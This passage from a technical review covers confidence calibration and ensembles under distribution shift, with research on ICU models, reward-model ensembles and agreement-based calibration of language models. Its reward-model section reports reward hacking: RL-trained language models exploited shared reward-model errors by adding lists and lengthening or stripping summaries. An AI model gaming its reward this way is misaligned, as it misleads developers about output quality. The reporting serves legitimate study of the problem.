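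For benzene molecules the factor was 1.4, so that ensemble was much better calibrated. It also used a different network design, so either the molecule or the design could explain the difference. Kahle and Zipoli advise calibrating the spread on validation data for each system. On the aluminium surface, however, choosing the cases with the most disagreement was barely better at finding large errors than choosing at random, and a multiplier cannot fix that problem.

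### Inputs far from the training data

Classifiers in an ensemble can even agree more as inputs move further from the training data. For example, two binary classifiers trained on the same data might have logits 0.5x and 0.3x for an input x. At x = 2, their probabilities for the positive class are 0.73 and 0.65. At x = 20, far outside the training range, they are 0.99995 and 0.998. Both models have a decision boundary at x = 0, and their probabilities keep rising as x increases. They would disagree at x = 20 only if training had left the sign of the slope uncertain.

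*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) reports this behaviour in networks that predict deaths in intensive care from hospital records. The researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in all the test records, then measured how well each method's uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals. The AUROC should have risen with the factor, but for most methods, including ordinary ensembles, it fell well below 0.5, meaning that they were more confident about the altered records than about the originals.

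Two methods resisted, the anchored ensemble described earlier and a Bayesian network. The anchored ensemble's members tend to differ more than those of an ordinary ensemble. The Bayesian network was much worse than the other methods at predicting deaths, so its uncertainty may have come from learning too little.

Less extreme cases were also hard to detect. Ulmer and colleagues left whole groups of patients out of training, such as those with a particular diagnosis or type of admission, and checked whether the methods were less certain about them. In one of the two hospital collections, the methods were noticeably less certain only about newborns. When emergency admissions were left out, uncertainty was barely better than chance at distinguishing them from other patients. The networks' AUROC for predicting death in that group was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general,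 so a hospital relying on the stated uncertainty would have received worse predictions without a warning.

### Misleading cues and chosen inputs

All the members of an ensemble can be wrong together even when the input is not extreme. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the scanner leaves a small mark on each image. The mark predicts disease well in the training data and may be easier to recognise than the disease, so every network in the ensemble learns to rely on it. A second hospital uses the portable scanner for everyone. There, five members might give a healthy patient probabilities of disease between 0.95 and 0.99. The ensemble's confidence would be about 0.97, with almost no disagreement between members.

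Held-out calibration at the first hospital would not expose this mistake, because the mark predicts disease equally well in the calibration set. The hospital would need labelled scans in which the mark and the disease do not occur together, such as portable scans of healthy patients.

Someone who wants to mislead the network can also deliberately choose inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a network gives 10,000 answers with 0.99 confidence and 100 are wrong, which is perfect calibration. Someone who finds those 100 inputs and submits only them will get a wrong answer every time, still with 0.99 confidence. A calibration set drawn from ordinary use doesn't represent inputs selected this way. An ensemble makes such inputs harder to find to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If the members share half of the 100 errors, 50 such inputs remain.

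### Reweighting for input shift

Some shifts are repairable with the calibration labels that already exist. In an input shift, a calibration example still shows correctly what happens for inputs like it, but the examples occur in the wrong proportions. Su and colleagues describe reweighting the calibration data as a common repair. Each example x receives the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common such an input is in the calibration data and q(x) is how common it is in deployment. To fit a temperature, one multiplies each example's log loss by its weight.

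In the example of the two groups, group A's share of the answers falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so its weight is 0.25. Group B's share rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so its weight is 4. If the calibration set has 1,000 answers at 0.9 confidence, 760 of the 800 from group A are right, and 140 of the 200 from group B. The weighted accuracy is

(0.25 × 760 + 4 × 140) / (0.25 × 800 + 4 × 200) = 0.75

which is the correct value for the new hospital. The cost is precision, because 200 patients now determine four fifths of the estimate. A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is 1,000² / 3,250, so the 1,000 calibration cases carry about as much information as 308 cases from the new hospital would. The standard error rises from 0.014 to about 0.025.

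If nobody has recorded the groups, engineers can estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs by training a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. With equal numbers of both, the weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)), where c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from deployment. For a patient in group B, the correct c(x) is 0.8, which gives a weight of 4. An overconfident classifier that outputs 0.9 would give a weight of 9, so the second classifier also needs to be well calibrated.

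Reweighting works only if the calibration set contains every kind of input that occurs in deployment. This condition, called overlap, fails for the unseen subtypes, because reweighting pictures of known breeds provides no evidence about a missing breed. It can also fail for whole data sets. Ulmer and colleagues plotted intensive care records from a single Boston hospital together with records from many American hospitals and found almost no overlap. Reweighting one data set to match the other would give a few unusual records enormous weights, and the effective sample size would be tiny.

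Weighting also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. If the network's accuracy on group B is 50% at the new hospital instead of 70%, the true accuracy at 0.9 confidence is 0.59, but the estimate from the weighted calibration data is still 0.75.

When each new patient's group is known, correcting each group separately is better than reweighting. Confidences of 0.95 for group A and 0.70 for group B remain correct for any mix of the two groups, as long as accuracy within each group does not change.

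### Correcting for label shift

If only the class frequencies have changed, from p(k) in the calibration data to q(k) in deployment for each class k, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

p′(k | x) ∝ p(k | x) · q(k) / p(k)

with the results rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example of a disease whose frequency rises from 10% to 50%, the factor is 5 for the disease and 0.56 for its absence, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.9.

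The new frequencies may be unknown, but unlabelled scans can reveal them. Suppose that on the calibration set the network flags 80% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who do not. On the new ward it flags 45% of all patients. If π is the new frequency of the disease, then

0.45 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

so π = 0.5. With 1,000 unlabelled scans, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.02, ignoring any uncertainty in the 80% and 10%. The method fails if the network flags both kinds of patient equally often, since the share it flags then says nothing about π.

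A more likely problem is that the examples within a class have changed too. Suppose the disease is still at 10% on the new ward, but a different scanner makes the network flag 41% of healthy patients. The network would again flag about 45% of all patients, so the calculation would again give π = 0.5. The correction would then raise the network's confidence that patients have the disease, even though most of the flagged patients don't.

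### Fresh labels

Recalibrating on labelled deployment cases requires neither premise, as long as later cases resemble the labelled ones. Su and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on images of the unseen subtypes closed most of the calibration gap for those subtypes. But that temperature suits only the unfamiliar images, so a system that also receives familiar ones needs some way to tell them apart.

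Li and Hoiem tried to solve this by making the temperature depend on a novelty score, T(x) = T₀ + T₁ · novelty(x). When they fitted T₀ and T₁ on familiar images, T₁ was usually zero, probably because those images contained too little novelty for its effect to show. When they included unfamiliar faces in the fitting data for the gender task, the method's log loss was 0.297, compared with 0.328 for a single temperature fitted on the same data and 0.313 for an ensemble of calibrated networks. They deliberately used data that a developer would not normally have, but the result shows how much even one network can gain from labelled unfamiliar images. They suggest collecting a small validation set sampled differently from the training data.

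Detecting miscalibration takes fewer labels than correcting it. If the true accuracy at 0.9 confidence has fallen to 0.75, then 100 labelled answers give an estimate with a standard error of 0.043, which is enough to show that the confidence is too high. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,900 labelled answers. In both cases the labelled answers should be a random sample. If a hospital follows up only its doubtful diagnoses, for example, the result may not reflect the accuracy of its diagnoses overall.

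### Online recalibration

If the data keep changing, the correction must be updated too, and a simple way is to refit it regularly on the most recent labelled cases. Suppose the accuracy at 0.9 confidence suddenly falls from 0.90 to 0.75, labels arrive 100 answers late, and the correction uses the last 400 labelled answers. The estimated accuracy doesn't change for the first 100 answers and reaches 0.75 only after about 500. Using the last 100 labels instead shortens this to about 200 answers but raises the standard error from 0.022 to 0.043. The method therefore needs labels that arrive quickly relative to how fast the data change.

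Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, address the same delay in forecasting, where outcomes become known only after the forecasts are due. Their method corrects forecasts rather than probabilities. It freezes the forecasting network and adds a small trainable correction, multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1, so a gate near 0 leaves the original forecast almost unchanged. The method always predicts first, then updates the correction after the outcomes arrive. It updates cautiously because late outcomes may describe conditions that have already passed.

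Until outcomes arrive, the method checks for input shift by measuring how much different versions of the correction disagree on recent data. Huang and colleagues report better accuracy and stability under both input shift and concept shift.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

Unlabelled deployment data are available immediately and usually cost little. They can show that the mix of patients has changed, that a measurement has moved outside its usual range, or that the network now predicts one class more often. If the hospital records group membership, these data are enough to detect the change from an 80/20 to a 20/80 mix and calculate the new weights.

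Confidence scores are much better at revealing a change in a large batch than at identifying individual unfamiliar inputs. On three of their data sets, Su and colleagues set a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images of seen subtypes. It flagged only 12% to 16% of images of unseen subtypes. In a batch of 1,000 images, the threshold would therefore flag about 50 if all were of seen subtypes and 120 to 160 if all were of unseen subtypes. That difference would be easy to detect, because chance would typically change the count of 50 by only about 7. If a tenth of the batch were unseen subtypes, the threshold would flag about 60 images, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary batch.

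A visible change in the inputs may also have little effect on performance. The two collections of intensive care records that Ulmer and colleagues compared hardly overlapped, yet networks trained on one ranked patients by risk of death about as well on the other. Average confidence can also understate the loss of accuracy. On the unseen ImageNet subtypes, confidence fell by 11 points while accuracy fell by 30.

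Only new labels can reveal a change confined to the relation between inputs and labels. Huang and colleagues build on a bound in which a model's error on new data is at most the sum of its error on the original data, a penalty for model complexity, a measure of how much the disagreement between models differs across the two sets of inputs, and a term for the change in labelling. Unlabelled inputs help estimate the disagreement term, but estimating the labelling term requires labels from the new data.

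## Language models and reward models, whose training data are out of reach

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most people use one through a service its developer hosts. They don't have the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which the model first learned, and couldn't afford to retrain the model if they did. Some developers publish a model's weights, but usually not its training data. Users of a closed model don't have the weights either, and some services return only text, without token probabilities. Services can change what they return, so users have to check the current documentation for the exact model.

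These limits rule out a deep ensemble of the model itself. Held-out calibration is still possible, but a user must first decide which output to treat as the model's confidence.

### The next token and the whole answer

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, not to whether an answer is true. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "The" 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.1. If every reply that begins with "The" goes on to name Canberra, the model's probability for the answer Canberra is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which is calibration of the token probabilities, from semantic calibration, which is calibration of answers to questions.

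A common shortcut is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reply. This keeps long replies from getting tiny probabilities, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a date, has 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.88. A user can also prompt the model to output its confidence as a number, which works even when the service returns only text.

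A third option is to ask the model the same question many times and measure its confidence in an answer by the share of replies that give it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have had only pretraining, are remarkably well calibrated by this measure, even though they are trained only to predict the next token.

Many services offer a temperature setting that uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but it applies to each token, and users choose it by hand to control how varied the text is. Lowering it usually makes repeated replies agree more often, whether or not they are right.

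### Ensembles of language models

Researchers use the word "ensemble" for several arrangements that differ in how much the members share:

| Ensemble | What varies | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained models | Starting weights and the sample of pretraining text | Design, source of the text, any later training data |
| Fine-tuned copies or adapters on one base model | Random choices during fine-tuning | Everything the base model learned |
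| Repeated samples from one model | Random choice of tokens | All weights and the prompt |
| Different prompts to one model | Wording of the question | All weights |

Only the first resembles the deep ensemble of 2016, and few organisations can afford it for a large model. An outsider could instead combine models from several developers, but these were probably trained on much of the same public text.

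Adapters reduce the number of weights that engineers must train and store for the second kind. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers freeze a model's weights and train pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to one of some chosen weight matrices in the model. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Several adapters can therefore use the same base model, but they can all inherit its mistakes, as other fine-tuned copies can.

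Repeated samples all come from one member, so in the entropy split described earlier, their variety reflects that member's own entropy, not disagreement between members. If a model has learned a popular misconception, 100 samples may all repeat it. Changing the prompt can show that an answer depends on the wording, but it won't expose a misconception that the model repeats however the question is phrased.

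### Reward models and the errors they share

The most detailed comparisons of language-model ensembles concern reward models. A reward model gives a score r to a reply, and developers use these scores to train a language model or to choose among its replies. They train the reward model on pairs of replies that people have compared, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people prefer A with probability 0.73.

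A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between its scores, which causes a problem for ensembles. If one model scores two replies 12 and 11, and another gives both much lower scores but also puts the first reply 1 point ahead, the models make identical predictions even though the spread of their scores suggests severe disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on the square of r(A) + r(B), the sum of the two replies' scores, which pulls both models towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

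A language model trained to earn high scores from a reward model tends to produce replies that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. This training causes a distribution shift by moving the replies away from those that people compared. Developers usually add a penalty for departing too far from the original language model. An ensemble of reward models might help further if its members overrate different replies.

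Early results on ensembles of reward models conflicted. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving (2022) had no success with them and suspected that the members were too alike because they shared one pretrained model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) argued that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking, but used synthetic preference labels rather than human ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising online posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that stay faithful to a news article.

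The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, but they also overrated each other's top choices more.

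Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five and used the average score to choose among sampled summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

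The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, the language model PaLM 2, was not trained on those comparisons. Its ratings also favored the ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking when the reward models' scores were used in reinforcement learning.

Pretraining the reward models separately did not prevent all reward hacking. About 8% of helpful replies in the human comparisons contained a list, but after reinforcement learning with the separately pretrained ensemble, about half did. Summaries of posts became twice as long, while summaries trained for faithfulness became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. For the summaries trained for faithfulness, ensembles helped only slightly, and varying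 the pretraining seed made little difference.

Many ways of combining the scores lower the reward when members disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one formula:

r̃ = −β log( average of exp(−rₘ / β) )

Here rₘ is the score from member m, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original language model. A very large β gives the average score, and a β close to 0 gives the lowest score. In between, the formula roughly subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the average. For scores of 2, 2 and −1, the average is 1, the lowest is −1, and β = 1 gives almost 0.

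If all three members wrongly give a score of 2, the result is 2 for any β. No such rule can penalise an error that every member makes. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the choice of rule made little difference, and the plain average usually performed best or close to it.

### Cheaper reward-model ensembles

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need rather than make their members more varied. Some methods train several small output layers on one frozen model, and others train several adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

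*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating the uncertainty of a reward: several small output networks, several LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Laplace approximation of a single linear output layer. Each method produced an interval around every reward. A comparison of two replies counted as confident if their intervals did not overlap. The main score rose with confident correct comparisons and fell with confident wrong ones.

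The linear layer with a Laplace approximation did best in most settings but fell behind the small output networks on one of three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The linear layer and the small output networks both keep the language model frozen, and they did much better when it had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose model, adapters and dropout did better than these two methods because they also train the layers below the output.

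This is useful to anyone who can download a ready-made reward model, but *RewardUQ* did not use the intervals in reinforcement learning. A method that ranks well on fixed comparisons could still fail once training pushes a language model towards outputs that exploit its errors.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles require too much computation for repeated use during training, and instead uses a single reward model with intervals computed by conformal prediction. The coverage guarantee for these intervals requires new replies to be exchangeable with the calibration replies, which may stop being true as reinforcement learning changes the replies.

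### Labels for open-ended answers

To calibrate a language model's answers, someone has to decide which ones are right. A program can compare the final number in a maths answer with the solution or run tests on computer code. For a short factual answer, a second model can check whether the answer and the reference each imply the other, so that "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" count as the same. Summaries are harder to check, because a program that counts the words a summary shares with a reference may mark a good summary as wrong if it uses different words.

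A user also can't check whether the pretraining data included the calibration questions. Public test questions are especially likely to have been included. Questions written after the model's release, or taken from the user's own private records, are safer. The correction is also specific to one version of the model, so it may no longer work if the developer replaces the model behind a service.

### What post-training does to calibration

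Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example replies and reinforcement learning. In an early example, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it less so. Mattei and Loureiro, citing 2025 research, report that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can each damage the calibration that pretraining produces.

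Ordinary fine-tuning can do the same. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models and measured them throughout training. The ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. By the end, the language model Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 17.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 98.5%.

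The remedy uses labelled validation data to find the stage of training at which the model is best calibrated, and keeps a frozen copy of the model from that stage. Training then restarts with two added penalties, which keep the new model's probabilities close to the frozen copy's and to probabilities based on how near each example lies to the centre of each class in the frozen copy's internal features.

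These are the ECEs of Llama3-8B with ordinary fine-tuning and with the penalties. In the last three rows, the test questions come from a different collection than the training questions:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Ordinary | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 17.2% | 3.6% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | SciQ | 6.4% | 2.2% |
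| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 9.3% |
| ARC-Easy | SciQ | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% |

Accuracy changed by at most half a point in the first three rows and fell by about two points when the model trained on ARC-Easy was tested on ARC-Challenge. Using a frozen copy from late in training raised the ECE on ARC-Challenge from 3.6% to 9.7%.

All the language tasks were multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to free text. They also don't show what reinforcement learning does. The main comparisons leave out temperature scaling, which someone with labelled validation data could apply without retraining the model. Users of a closed model cannot use the remedy, since it changes how the model is trained.

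### Whether a correction carries over to another task

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether the correction learned from one task's labels can be reused on another task, with language models acting as judges. Each judge received an answer written by a small language model and output a probability that the answer was correct. The eight tasks included maths, coding, summarising and reading comprehension, with 40 answers per task.

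For every judge and every ordered pair of tasks, Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on 24 labelled answers from the first task and tested them on 24 answers from the second. They also fitted corrections on 16 other labelled answers from the second task. Thirteen judges and a repeat with answers from a different model gave 1,176 transfers in total. These are the results for the 448 transfers in the main experiment, which used eight open-weight judges:

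| Correction | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | Pooled from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the same task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the same task | −0.136 | 12% |

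All five corrections helped on average. Sixteen labels from the right task were more useful than 24 from the wrong one, but the difference was small for temperature scaling, whose two rates of harm have nearly the same 95% intervals (2% to 26% and 0% to 24%). The difference was much larger for Platt scaling. In a fifth of the fits on another task, its slope fell below 0.01, so it gave almost every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy of the task it was fitted on.

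Stronger judges gained less from corrections fitted on another task. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted this way worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers. Using 16 labels from the target task improved the score by 0.118. The one closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. Its score worsened by 0.052 with Platt scaling from another task and improved by 0.052 with the 16 labels. A single judge is weak evidence about closed models in general.

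After temperature scaling on 16 labels, the judges were still far from calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.254. With only six answers in each bin, chance alone could produce an ECE of roughly 0.13 to 0.16, so the true error was probably smaller but still large. Two of the tasks also used word overlap to decide which answers were right.

A better Brier score did not always lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab considered a system that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.5 for each one it declines. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. The average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

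The difference in the judge's measured accuracy between the two tasks is a poor predictor of which transfers will fail. In the main experiment, its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). For answers from the second model, the correlation was 0.09. Measuring the difference also takes labels from the new task, which the user could instead use to fit a temperature. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal test that uses the difference to prove that a correction has failed, but even with 1,024 labels from each task it detected only 13% of the failures.

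The standard corrections for distribution shift didn't help either. Reweighting requires the two tasks' questions to overlap, but a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, and the reweighted correction scored the same as the ordinary one. A correction for label shift made the judge's average Brier score worse than no correction.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from its unlabelled data alone. Suppose a judge gives every answer in the new task the same score. The unlabelled data would be identical whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers were right, so any method must report the same probability in both cases and be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. A method without labels therefore has to assume something about how the data relate to correctness.

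### Calibrating on agreement instead of labels

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, assume that a model is right about as often as it agrees with itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled questions like those the model will meet in use.
2. Have the model answer each question twice, and record the confidence score of the first answer, such as its token probability.
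3. Record 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.
4. Fit isotonic regression from the scores to these ones and zeros, as if they were correctness labels.
5. In use, generate one answer and report its corrected score.

For example, if 100 questions have scores near 0.9 and the second answer matches the first on 70 of them, the method outputs 0.7 for such scores. Two answers per question are enough because the match rate over many questions with similar scores is an unbiased estimate of their average consistency. A single match is only weak evidence of how consistently the model answers a given question.

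Zollo and colleagues also used half of the calibration questions to train a new score that predicts agreement from the model's internal state, then used the other half to correct it. A third version needs only the model's text. It takes its features from a separate open model that processes the question and answer, and it uses five answers per question to train the score.

They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on maths and factual questions, with 400 questions for calibration and 600 for testing in each of 36 combinations of model and data set. The averages were:

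| Confidence estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, corrected on agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| New score from internal state, two answers per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| New score from text only | 0.083 | 0.159 | 0.705 |
| Share of 100 further samples that agree | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
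| New score trained and corrected on true labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Correcting token probabilities on agreement removed about two thirds of their ECE without labels. The corrected scores were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Drawing 100 samples for every question the deployed model receives was much better at this, but it takes about 100 times as much computation. The text-only version should suit closed models, although Zollo and colleagues did not test any.

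The assumption has a precise form. If C is the reported confidence, S the chance that another answer would agree, and Z is 1 when the answer is right, then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the calibration error for correctness, and the first term on the right is the calibration error for agreement. Zollo and colleagues prove that the agreement error shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, though slowly. Halving their bound takes 64 times as many questions, ignoring a logarithm. The last term is the gap between agreement and correctness, which more unlabelled questions cannot reduce.

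The row with 100 samples shows roughly how large that gap is, because that many samples measure agreement almost exactly. Its ECE was 0.037 on maths but 0.144 on factual questions. A reasoning model that makes a calculation error may well get a different result next time, whereas a model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat it. With true labels, the ECE on factual questions was 0.064.

A correction learned from agreement on one task can also worsen calibration on another. When Zollo and colleagues calibrated on one maths collection and tested on a different one, correcting token probabilities on agreement raised the ECE from 0.101 to 0.140, while the new score from the model's internal state gave 0.095. Among factual collections, the two methods lowered the ECE from 0.290 to 0.180 and 0.157 respectively. A user who moves to a new task can avoid reusing the old correction by collecting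 fresh pairs of answers to the new task's questions, which requires computation but no labels.
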